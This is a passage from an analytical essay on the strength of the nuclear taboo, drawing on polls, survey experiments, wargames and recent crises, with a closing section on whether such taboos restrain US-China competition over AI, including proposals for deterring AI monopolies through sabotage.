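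Carpenter, a political scientist who runs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thinks the pessimistic experiments have misled people. Her article *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025) draws on the lab's polling. In one survey, 83 percent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live, according to UMass Amherst. The lab deliberately included people who might have to carry out such an order. Its *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) reports that half of the 1,500 respondents were veterans or serving in the military, and that the two halves gave nearly identical answers. Carpenter says the share of Americans who consider nuclear use illegal has stayed at 83 percent since 2017.

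The lab also asked Americans with military training when a president should be able to use nuclear weapons. Before the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, 31 percent said whenever the president decides it is necessary, 48 percent said only in "extreme and limited circumstances", and 21 percent said never. During the war, the share choosing "extreme and limited circumstances" grew to 61 percent and the share answering "never" did not change, which implies that about 18 percent would still have let the president decide.

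These responses are good evidence that soldiers want limits on the president, and they count against the idea that military people are more favorable toward nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence of a taboo. The question about populated areas does not separate opposition to nuclear weapons from opposition to killing civilians. When the war made the subject urgent, support shifted from presidential discretion to tighter limits, but the share who ruled out nuclear use altogether did not grow. Most of the military respondents seem to hold what Sagan called a contingent taboo.

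Battistelli and Farruggia argue that polls and experiments give different results because they measure different things. An ordinary poll records an opinion, which is a detached judgment about a general principle, while the crisis story in an experiment brings out an attitude, which is more emotional and closer to action. Critics of the experiments object that a frightening article can push people towards an answer. The article about Libya, for example, had a headline saying that the Joint Chiefs believed a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. Dill, Sagan and Valentino reply that a real crisis would be far more emotional than any mock article, so their results probably underestimate support for nuclear use.

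Polls and experiments also present people with very different trade-offs, so it would be surprising if their results agreed. In terms of the earlier inequality for a leader's choice, an ordinary poll doesn't specify the gain from a nuclear strike, *G*, so respondents think mainly about its moral cost, *M*. The early experiments described crises in which *G* was large and the enemy had no nuclear weapons, which removed most of the expected retaliation. Polls are a better guide to how people would react to a president who talked casually about using nuclear weapons, and experiments are a better guide to how they would react after thousands of their own soldiers had died.

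### Whether attitudes have moved since 2022

Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine might have made nuclear use seem more normal, or more frightening. The most direct evidence comes from a survey of Russians carried out before the full-scale invasion. *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (Smetana and Onderco 2023) presented respondents with a scenario in which Russia was losing a war with NATO in the Baltics. They were significantly more averse to a nuclear strike than to a similar conventional one. About 28 percent would have agreed with a limited nuclear strike on NATO.

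The researchers repeated the story in June 2024 with 1,600 people across Russia, and the figure was 29 percent (Smetana and Onderco 2024, *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*). They added a story in which Russia would lose Crimea unless it used a nuclear weapon against a military target in Ukraine. Again about seven in ten disagreed with using it, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no alliance that would retaliate for it. Like the desert bunker story, this tests for a restraint other than deterrence, though some respondents may have expected NATO to respond anyway. More people, 36 percent, accepted a nuclear explosion over the Black Sea as a warning.

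Overall support for nuclear use can stay stable even when the attitudes behind it change. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, a summary of the later study, suggests that nuclear use came to seem more normal in Russia, but that fear of NATO retaliation also grew, cancelling out the effect. If so, part of the restraint that used to come from aversion now comes from fear, and support for nuclear use could rise if Russians stopped believing that NATO would respond.

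Poll results from the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, have changed much more. Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026) gives the share of Russians who thought using nuclear weapons in the war in Ukraine could be justified.

| Date of poll | Nuclear use could be justified |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 39 percent |
| June 2025 | 24 percent |
| June 2026 | 29 percent |

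In the last of these polls, 60 percent said nuclear use could not be justified. Levada usually interviews about 1,600 people, so the fall of 15 points is far too large to be due to chance, and the later rise of five points is probably real too. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia, and Putin loosened the stated conditions for nuclear use. These events may explain that month's peak. A deep-seated revulsion should not change this much in seven months. The experiments of 2021 and 2024 came before the peak, so they could not have detected it.

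All Russian figures are somewhat uncertain, because people in a repressive state at war may give the answer that seems safest. But the government's commentators have often called for nuclear strikes, so fear of the authorities would more likely exaggerate support for nuclear use than opposition to it.

Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. Onderco, Smetana and Etienne (2023), in *Hawks in the making?*, surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022 and found them more willing to use nuclear weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine. The change cannot come from a different sample, but the second survey took place only four months into the war, and the shock may since have worn off. Lotfian (2025), in *Nuclear Threats in the Ukraine War*, concludes that Russia's threats have weakened the taboo, although most people still oppose nuclear use.

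*Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026), a much larger study still under way, has repeated experiments from before the invasion with 13,200 respondents in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. The researchers presented the work at a conference in June 2026, but the abstract does not report whether support for nuclear use rose or fell. Repeating the same stories is the right way to detect change, since earlier studies disagree mostly because their respondents read different things.

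### Age and the memory of 1945

If memory of Hiroshima maintains the taboo, older people should be more opposed to nuclear weapons than younger ones. The Italian survey fits this, since younger respondents were more likely to see nuclear weapons as just more powerful than other weapons and sometimes appropriate. The difference remained after Battistelli and Farruggia controlled for education, politics and attitudes to crime and punishment.

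But very few of those older Italians could have remembered 1945. The comparison is mostly between people who grew up during the Cold War and people who did not, so any memories that shaped their views are more likely to be of missile crises, fallout and protest marches. A person who is now 79 was fifteen during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Inkstick's *Sustaining the Nuclear Taboo* gives that crisis much of the credit for turning Americans against the bomb, because it made them imagine being the target. The taboo is older than the crisis, since Dulles was already complaining about it in 1953, but the crisis may well have strengthened it.

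Other evidence shows the opposite effect or no consistent effect. Americans with the freshest memory of 1945 approved of the bombings most. In a Pew poll seventy years later, 70 percent of Americans aged 65 and over still called the bombings justified, compared with 47 percent of those under 30. The older group had grown up hearing that the bomb ended the war and saved American soldiers. Smetana and colleagues found no consistent effect of age among British and American government employees and British parliamentarians.

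Researchers also cannot tell from a single survey whether young people differ because of when they were born or because they are young. If the young Italians become more cautious as they age, the taboo will not weaken when they replace their parents. To find out, researchers would have to ask people born in the same years the same question over several decades, but the survey experiments are only about fifteen years old. For now, the claim that the taboo is fading with living memory rests mainly on one Italian survey, and the American evidence on Hiroshima contradicts it.

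### Officials

Officials, not the public, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* suggested that officials might think much like the public, but later research has found them more reluctant to use these weapons. Reid Pauly studied Cold War wargames in which American officials and officers acted out crises, and found strong resistance to nuclear use. A 2024 survey found that British parliamentarians strongly opposed nuclear strikes even when the strikes had large military advantages.

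Smetana and colleagues asked whether public opinion could overcome this reluctance. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, along with 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy jobs. Each participant played a national security adviser. In the main scenario, Iran attacked American or British bases with nerve agents after the president or prime minister had publicly threatened a nuclear response. The attack killed about 4,700 troops and 6,100 civilians. A limited nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, while a conventional strike had a moderate chance but would do less harm to civilians. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent opposed it.

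| Group | Would advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | If the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34 percent | 57 percent |
| UK government employees | 26 percent | 42 percent |
| UK parliamentarians | 19 percent | 35 percent |

The change among parliamentarians was the same size as among British employees but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, probably because there were so few parliamentarians. Participants also expected their leader to be more inclined to use nuclear weapons when the public favoured it. An official who personally opposes a strike may therefore give up arguing against it, or start building a coalition to stop it.

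In a second story, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Public opinion made less difference here, and its effect was statistically significant only among the British government employees. In a third, participants judged how likely India was to answer a Pakistani nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The share of participants who thought this likely rose by 13 to 25 percentage points when most Indians in the story supported it. A public that strongly opposes nuclear weapons may therefore restrain its own government and make that government's nuclear threats less believable.

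These results support Tannenwald's account of how public disgust restrained Eisenhower and Nixon, but they also show public approval having the opposite effect. The percentages are less reliable, because most of the government employees came from an online survey platform and few can have worked on nuclear policy. Still, the scenario resembled the choice George H. W. Bush faced over Iraqi gas in 1990. He ruled out a nuclear reply, whereas a third of the American employees would have advised one in the Iranian case even with four-fifths of the public opposed.

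### From a survey answer to a leader's decision

Every experiment of this kind starts with a nuclear strike already proposed. Under a strict taboo, the adviser would never have proposed it, so the experiments miss the stage at which the taboo would have most of its effect. When a researcher describes a nuclear strike as one of two plans prepared by senior officers, respondents learn that serious people consider it acceptable. In the conjoint experiment they also had to choose one strike from each pair, whereas Truman in effect refused both over the Yalu dam, where the largest conventional bomb had failed.

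A leader in a real war would also lack the precise odds given to survey respondents, and would have to judge whether the intelligence was right and whether the enemy's allies would join in. The leader might go days without sleep, get conflicting advice from generals, and bear personal responsibility for the dead. Some of these conditions would make nuclear use less likely, and others more likely. Ordinary polls do not help predict wartime decisions either, because people who say "never" in peacetime give up nothing by saying it.

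Public opinion could also change quickly once a leader had acted. Koch and Wells found that Americans were more likely to support a nuclear attack when the president made the decision than when they made it themselves. Officials, who have been found to follow the public, have a reason to hold back when polls before a crisis show large majorities against nuclear use. But a president who has already decided can expect some of that opposition to turn into approval, at least for a while, so polls may overstate the outrage that would follow an attack.

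## How a major war could break the nuclear taboo, and what might follow

In a war between great powers, leaders would consider a nuclear strike only if the fighting led them to, whereas survey respondents are asked to consider one. A government might be losing so badly that it feared for its survival, or conventional attacks might begin to destroy its nuclear forces. Its generals might suggest a strike so small that it hardly seemed to break the taboo. Or the enemy might use a nuclear weapon first, and the government would have to decide how to respond.

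No major war has yet broken the nuclear taboo, so much of the evidence comes from wargames, in which officers, officials and researchers play the opposing governments. Wargames can show which choices informed people consider, but they are a poor guide to how often leaders would make those choices, because the players are not responsible for real deaths and the organisers write the scenario.

### A side that is losing

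A war over Taiwan could reach this point within weeks. China lands an army on the island, but American submarines and missiles sink the ships that supply it, and the troops run short of ammunition. China's leaders have told their people for decades that Taiwan is part of China, and they fear that the Communist Party would not survive the surrender of an army there. A nuclear strike on American bases or Taiwanese troops begins to look like the only way to prevent that surrender.

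In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham report on 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure on the Chinese teams to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and defeat threatened Communist rule. Cancian and Heginbotham call nuclear use at that point "gambling for resurrection", because leaders who will lose power anyway have little more to lose if the gamble fails. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade the Chinese teams from using nuclear weapons.

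The earlier inequality suggests why. An offer that lets China's leaders end the war without falling from power reduces *G*, what they would gain from a nuclear strike. A threat only raises *pD*, the expected retaliation, which matters less to people who already expect ruin. The team's Arms Control Association article, *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, adds that the games gave no support for building more U.S. nuclear weapons.

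Keay and Peters (2026), in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from an exercise set in 2030. They concluded that America's early reluctance to risk escalation had led to its conventional defeat. The Heritage Foundation, the conservative institute that hosted the exercise, also found that the American-led side could come under strong pressure to use nuclear weapons, and that the United States would run short of precise conventional ones. These findings usefully correct accounts in which only China is tempted to use nuclear weapons. But the organisers ran the exercise only once and had written nuclear escalation into the scenario, three weeks into the war, so the 15 earlier games are better evidence about what pushes a losing side towards nuclear use.

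A long war might be as dangerous as a quick defeat. *Over the Brink* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security, used two exercises to examine a drawn-out war over Taiwan and found that such a war could make it easier for China to turn to nuclear coercion.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

A state can also come close to using nuclear weapons when it is not losing the war. Suppose American aircraft attack Chinese missile bases to protect ships near Taiwan. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and American pilots may not know which kind they are hitting. American forces also attack radars, submarines and communications, all for ordinary military reasons. Commanders in Beijing see that some of their nuclear launchers have been destroyed, and they lose contact with others. They cannot tell whether the United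 States is trying to disarm them, and they may decide to launch nuclear weapons while they still can.

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge concluded in a 2017 article that this danger was real, mainly because Chinese leaders might misread the purpose of the American campaign. According to Sukin and Mukherjee in *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, a collection of essays on nuclear policy, a 2022 North Korean law allows nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on the country's leadership or nuclear command, or when North Korea judges such an attack to be imminent. The law also allows nuclear use to stop a war from growing or dragging on, which could cover almost any war.

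The war in Ukraine has partly tested whether conventional attacks on nuclear forces lead to nuclear use. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar that watches for incoming nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025, drones hidden in trucks attacked Russian strategic bombers at several air bases, one of them in Siberia, and destroyed about ten aircraft by American estimates. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use after attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response, yet Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. This is encouraging, but bombers are the least important part of Russia's nuclear force, and nobody in Moscow could think that Ukraine was about to destroy the rest. If the United States attacked Chinese or Russian launchers, that fear would be much harder to dismiss.

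### A small strike presented as an exception

A government that wants the effect of a nuclear weapon without the condemnation might choose a target with few people near it. *The World After* (Fitzpatrick 2009), a study of what might follow nuclear use, lists several possibilities, including a warning shot over empty land, a nuclear depth charge against a submarine, and an explosion high in the atmosphere that disables electronics. The government would then say that it had used one weapon for one military purpose and would use no more.

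CNAS (2023) reported two earlier exercises on Taiwan in which both Chinese teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out. Neither team saw a need to use a nuclear weapon early in the war, but one later used a low-yield weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* explains that the Chinese teams were willing to consider limited use because they did not expect a nuclear reply. The American teams had trouble believing that China would use a nuclear weapon at all. Pressure for nuclear use was low in both games, but limited use becomes much more likely when one side expects no nuclear reply and the other isn't preparing for such an attack.

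The taboo is in danger if other governments accept the argument from reduced harm that Larkin and Goddard describe. Fitzpatrick argues that a careful strike could therefore damage the taboo more than a reckless one. If a warhead kills 200 sailors far out at sea and other countries barely object, the next government that wants to use a nuclear weapon can argue about how many deaths are too many, and there is no longer a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

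### Nuclear reprisal

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons first, so a government that has suffered a nuclear attack can retaliate with nuclear weapons and still claim to respect the taboo. In the world wars, governments also defended unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of cities as retaliation.

A war between Russia and NATO that breaks the nuclear taboo might begin in the Baltic. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a wargame that opened with Russia moving into a Baltic state to show that NATO could not "defend every inch". If NATO counterattacked and drove Russian forces back, Russia might fire a low-yield nuclear weapon to stop the counterattack.

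American officials had already played out a similar crisis in a war game under President Barack Obama, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb* (2020). Deputy officials decided to answer the simulated Russian nuclear strike with conventional forces and to rally other countries against Moscow. When their superiors played the same scenario, they chose to fire nuclear weapons at Belarus, which had no part in the attack, because they wanted to retaliate without hitting Russia.

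Two contributors to the workshop on North Korea described by Hahn and colleagues argue for a conventional reply. The political theorist Thomas Doyle says that nuclear retaliation might restore deterrence, but that a state does not preserve a taboo by breaking it. The political scientist Frank Sauer argues that a single violation does not start to erode a norm unless others treat it as acceptable. An American nuclear reply, he says, would suggest that even respected states now considered nuclear weapons usable.

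Their advice could help the taboo and still fail to end the war. Heginbotham said that no American team in the CSIS-MIT games gave up after China used nuclear weapons. California Insider's *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* reports that China generally used more nuclear weapons when the Americans fought on with conventional forces, and that general nuclear war followed when the Americans struck Chinese cities. The Heritage exercise suggested that nuclear fighting could stop short of an all-out exchange, but even limited nuclear fighting could be catastrophic. The Stimson Center estimates that a Baltic war in which the two sides used only 20 nuclear weapons could kill nearly a million people.

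### Threats, tests and lost treaties since 2022

Governments can weaken the nuclear taboo without detonating a nuclear weapon. Days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. In September he said that Russia would use "all available means" to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* argues that such threats wear the taboo away without breaking it. A report on nuclear norms republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that other countries defended the norm against nuclear threats less firmly than the norms against testing and proliferation, and gave their hesitant response to Russia as the main example.

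On 19 November 2024 Russia published a new nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that endangered "the very existence of the state". The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which is a clear reference to Ukraine and its Western suppliers. It mentions massed drones crossing the border as well.

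Ukraine has since sent large numbers of drones across that border many times, but Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. The doctrine is therefore a poor guide to what Moscow will do, though by publishing it Russia still signals to other governments that nuclear weapons can be used in response to more kinds of war. Nuclear exercises send much the same signal. Schneider (2026), in *Russia’s May 2026 Nuclear Exercise*, calls that exercise clearly the largest in years. It involved unusually many shorter-range nuclear forces, and Russian and Belarusian forces trained together in commanding nuclear weapons for the first time.

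India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but its defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. After the ceasefire, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

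Neither country used a nuclear weapon, and both could claim success. That may encourage each to fight harder next time, assuming the other will again hold back. Schelling warned in 2005 that the greatest risk in South Asia was a military emergency that invited "some limited experiment" with nuclear weapons, because there was no precedent for what would happen next.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States did not formally agree to do the same. War on the Rocks is sceptical of such treaties, arguing that Russia began violating an earlier one, on intermediate-range missiles, once its strategic interests had changed.

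The end of New START is only weak evidence that the nuclear taboo has declined. The treaty limited the number of warheads but did not restrict their use, and the taboo grew during decades when arsenals were much larger. The loss of inspections and notifications matters more, because each side now knows less about the other's forces and could more easily mistake a conventional campaign for an attempt to disarm it.

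Talk of nuclear testing bears more directly on how people see the weapons. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then told his officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denied. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, most recently in 2017.

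Schelling knew of no stronger argument for a complete test ban than its symbolic effect. If nearly 200 countries ratified one, he thought, it would greatly reinforce the belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, new tests would make nuclear explosions seem more ordinary. But they might also revive revulsion at the weapons, as fallout did in the 1950s. Underground tests would probably have less of either effect.

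Several European governments have meanwhile given up a different humanitarian limit, the 1997 Ottawa Convention's ban on anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal.

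These democracies had accepted the ban on mines, and five of them dropped it before anyone attacked them. This supports the view that governments reconsider moral limits on weapons once they feel threatened. But mines are only loosely comparable to nuclear weapons. They are cheap and useful to a defender, and Russia, China and the United States never joined the ban.

### The case that the taboo held

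World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* reports that a panel of scholars agreed threats are a poor measure of the taboo. Lauren Sukin pointed out that the taboo concerns use, so a threat cannot violate it. Rebecca Gibbons added that nuclear deterrence has always depended on threats. Hautecouverture (2026), in *Is there a nuclear world order?*, observes that interest in nuclear weapons has always risen with fears of their use, and that each time people announce the weapons' "return". He still accepts that governments have abandoned most arms control treaties.

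Russia's military position in the autumn of 2022 tested the nuclear taboo more severely than any speech had. Ukrainian forces had broken the Russian line near Kharkiv and were threatening to trap a Russian army around Kherson. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if that army was about to collapse. Russia withdrew across the Dnipro River that November without using a nuclear weapon, even though Ukraine had none.

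Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* attributes the restraint to advice from Russian commanders, public pressure from China and India, and probably private pressure from Washington. It adds that a leader who used the bomb would be remembered as only the second to do so. The Chinese and Indian pressure is the best sign of a norm, since Russia needed both countries as customers and neither was going to attack it. World opinion had similarly restrained Eisenhower.

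But American officials had also warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and an orderly retreat gave Putin a tolerable alternative to nuclear use. The tradition of non-use held, and the taboo probably contributed, though nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much. Russian public opinion swung sharply between 2024 and 2026, so it offers little assurance about the next crisis.

### Whether a broken taboo would mend

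Schelling asked whether a later president would have thought the years of non-use worth protecting if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea. He also asked whether Israel would have resisted the temptation to use them in 1973, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, if Nixon had used them in Vietnam. He answered that nobody knows, and described two possibilities. The horror of Hiroshima might have repeated itself and strengthened the taboo. Or the weapons might have proved effective, and people might have come to believe that they saved lives on both sides. Much would have depended on how carefully the user kept to military targets.

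The invented figures from the small war illustrate how much the public reaction would matter. Another state's nuclear strike would remove the 25 points for the unbroken record. If the next leader stood to gain 20 points from a strike and expected to lose 6 to retaliation, that leader would refrain only if the moral and political penalty stayed above 14.

| After another state's nuclear strike | Moral and political cost | Total cost of use | Decision when the gain is 20 |
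|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed horror | 60 | 66 | Refrain |
| No change in attitudes | 30 | 36 | Refrain |
| The strike seems to have worked | 10 | 16 | Use |

If the breach renewed horror at nuclear weapons, the next leader would have slightly more reason to hold back than before the breach, when the total was 61. But that restraint would depend almost entirely on attitudes, because the record of non-use would have been broken.

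Fitzpatrick expects both of Schelling's reactions at once. Citizens in many countries would demand disarmament, while governments that felt vulnerable would rely more on nuclear weapons or try to get their own. Support for getting them is already strong in South Korea, where about 70 percent of people favoured it in 2024, according to an essay by Do Young Lee in the collection by Sukin and Mukherjee. The share of South Koreans who believed that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them fell from 51 to 39 percent in a year. If an American ally suffered a nuclear attack and the United States did not retaliate, even if it held back to preserve the taboo, South Korea might well build a bomb.

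Who broke the taboo would also matter. Fitzpatrick thinks use by terrorists would damage it least, because nobody expects them to observe it, and use by one of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would damage it most. The political scientist Jeffrey Lantis told the North Korea workshop that the taboo is part of a group of related norms and treaties, which could survive one violation and even grow stronger. Since he spoke, New START has expired and Russia has withdrawn its ratification of the test ban, so that group is now weaker.

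### What the bombing of cities suggests

Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, use the earlier norm against bombing cities to work out which of Schelling's possibilities is more likely. They argue that the answer depends on why states observe the nuclear norm. If the norm rests on moral feeling, other states would respond mainly to the suffering a breach causes, whereas if it rests on strategy, they would respond mainly to whether the breach benefited the state that committed it.

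| What others see after the breach | A moral norm | A strategic norm |
|---|---|---|
| Many civilians die | Grows stronger through revulsion | Little change, unless the killing brings retaliation |
| Few civilians die | Weakens, because the weapon looks less monstrous | Little change |
| The attack succeeds | Little change | Weakens, because others copy it |
| The attack fails or brings disaster | Little change | Grows stronger |

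During the Second World War, the suffering in bombed cities did not restore the limit on bombing them, and people who were revolted by it called for reprisals as readily as for restraint. Gibbons and Lieber conclude that the norm against using nuclear weapons is much more fragile than most analysts think.

The bombing record also fits the strategic version imperfectly. A strategic norm should have recovered once bombing gave poor results, but after the Butt Report Britain chose larger targets because it had no other way to hurt Germany. Whether the nuclear taboo recovers after a first strike may therefore depend as much on the alternatives open to the next desperate government as on the results of that strike.

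The norm also recovered eventually. In *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, a Boston College thesis, Baker (2023) finds that it weakened badly during the twentieth century but never died. Enforcement best explains the norm's strength, but the leading power often weakened it, so other states and institutions had to do much of the enforcing. The treaty that banned area bombing came 32 years after the end of the Second World War. The ban on gas recovered faster, within a decade of Ypres. If a broken nuclear taboo took as long to recover as either of these, other governments might use nuclear weapons during those years.

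The nuclear taboo has some advantages that the limit on bombing lacked. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, and governments have a long record of non-use to protect. A single breach would therefore be easier to condemn than a raid that hit both a factory and the houses around it.

The analogy is weakest on retaliation. Twenty-nine months passed between Hitler's promise of September 1939 and Britain's order to attack civilian morale, and each raid made the next a little easier to accept. A missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and a large nuclear exchange could kill more people on its first day than bombing killed in Germany during the whole war. Leaders who had just exchanged one or two warheads would have a far stronger reason to stop than Churchill or Hitler had, but much less time to do it.

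If they stopped, it would probably be because they feared destruction, however much of the taboo remained. The taboo would matter more in later wars, especially against opponents without nuclear weapons. The bombing analogy is most convincing for wars against such opponents, because a government that had seen another use a nuclear weapon and win could expect to do the same without losing its own cities.

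## Whether these taboos restrain competition over AI

The United States and China compete over AI by almost every means short of force. Washington limits which chips China can buy, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate, but neither has bombed the other's data centres. One argument is that the taboos on total war and nuclear use help explain this restraint. Rivals can tolerate each other's progress in AI as long as they expect nobody to use unlimited means. Advanced AI could make using such means far more rewarding. A major war would end that expectation and any limits on AI that the two sides had accepted.

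### Why China has put up with American progress

The absence of attacks so far shows little about whether China trusts American restraint, because its leaders may have other reasons not to attack. They may not believe that AI will become decisive. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field. China's leaders may also expect to stay close behind by copying or stealing American models, or they may fear what the United States would do after an attack.

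A better test would be a case in which a government believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and still did nothing. No government has yet been in that position. The nearest case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the Soviet Union endured while it built its own bomb. But the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, so the American lead, though large, was not decisive.

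### What a decisive lead would change

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two sizes of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons. AI might help it track submarines, find every mobile missile launcher, or shoot down any missiles that survived a first attack.

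A strategic monopoly would remove most of the restraints on a leader in the earlier inequality. The leader would have more to gain from an attack, *G*, and almost no retaliation to fear, *pD*. If the attack used no nuclear weapon, it would not break the record of non-use, *V*, either, so only the moral and political consequences, *M*, would still restrain the leader.

Such a monopoly may be impossible. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, so an attack that disabled 95 percent of them would leave 30. Delaney thinks that dozens might survive even an attack planned by an early superintelligence, partly because states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also consider it far from clear that anyone could gain a decisive advantage. But a government that expected to lose its deterrent might start a war even if it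 was mistaken.

### The temptation to attack first

Patell and Guest write that a state tempted to attack preventively would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its rival is about to get one, and whether the rival would use it to destroy states that lag behind.

Suppose the state that is behind puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 percent (the numbers are invented). If it waits, its chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent. Attacking the rival's data centres would remove that danger but carry a 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous nuclear war, so waiting is safer. If the state became certain that a decisive advantage was possible and close, its chance of destruction from waiting would rise to 40 percent, and attacking would look safer. To prevent an attack, the rival would then have to persuade the state that its chance of being destroyed once the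 rival had the advantage was below 15 percent.

Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians dispute whether Russell wanted an attack or only the threat of one. Neither attack took place, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Preventive attack is therefore not taboo in itself. States have used it against weaker countries without nuclear weapons, but none has yet used it against a nuclear-armed great power.

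### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of a rival's AI monopoly to produce a kind of stability, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would be ready to sabotage any AI project that threatened its survival, and because every state knew this, none would race for a monopoly.

Sabotage would start covertly. A state's spies would learn what a rival was building, and then a bribed or blackmailed insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished system performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, the state could launch overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

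Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defending data centres is impractical because no one can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. They want states to preserve this vulnerability, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences in 1972. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody destroys a facility that only runs consumer services.

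The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is an unmistakable event. A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project is finished, while the research could also produce medicines and ordinary software. Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. He adds, in reply, that vague threats can deter. Russia doesn't know which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. This is a fair answer for small provocations, but it is less reassuring when a government may have only months to decide whether its survival is at stake.

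The threats might also fail for more familiar reasons. American leaders could think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. They could move AI work into hardened sites or spread it across many places. China could also expect fierce retaliation for any attack on American soil.

Delaney divides the case for deterrence by sabotage into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it.

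| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70 percent |
| China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60 percent |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60 percent |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which he treats as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But by his definition the delay comes with China's attacks, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, therefore has a probability of about 17 percent.

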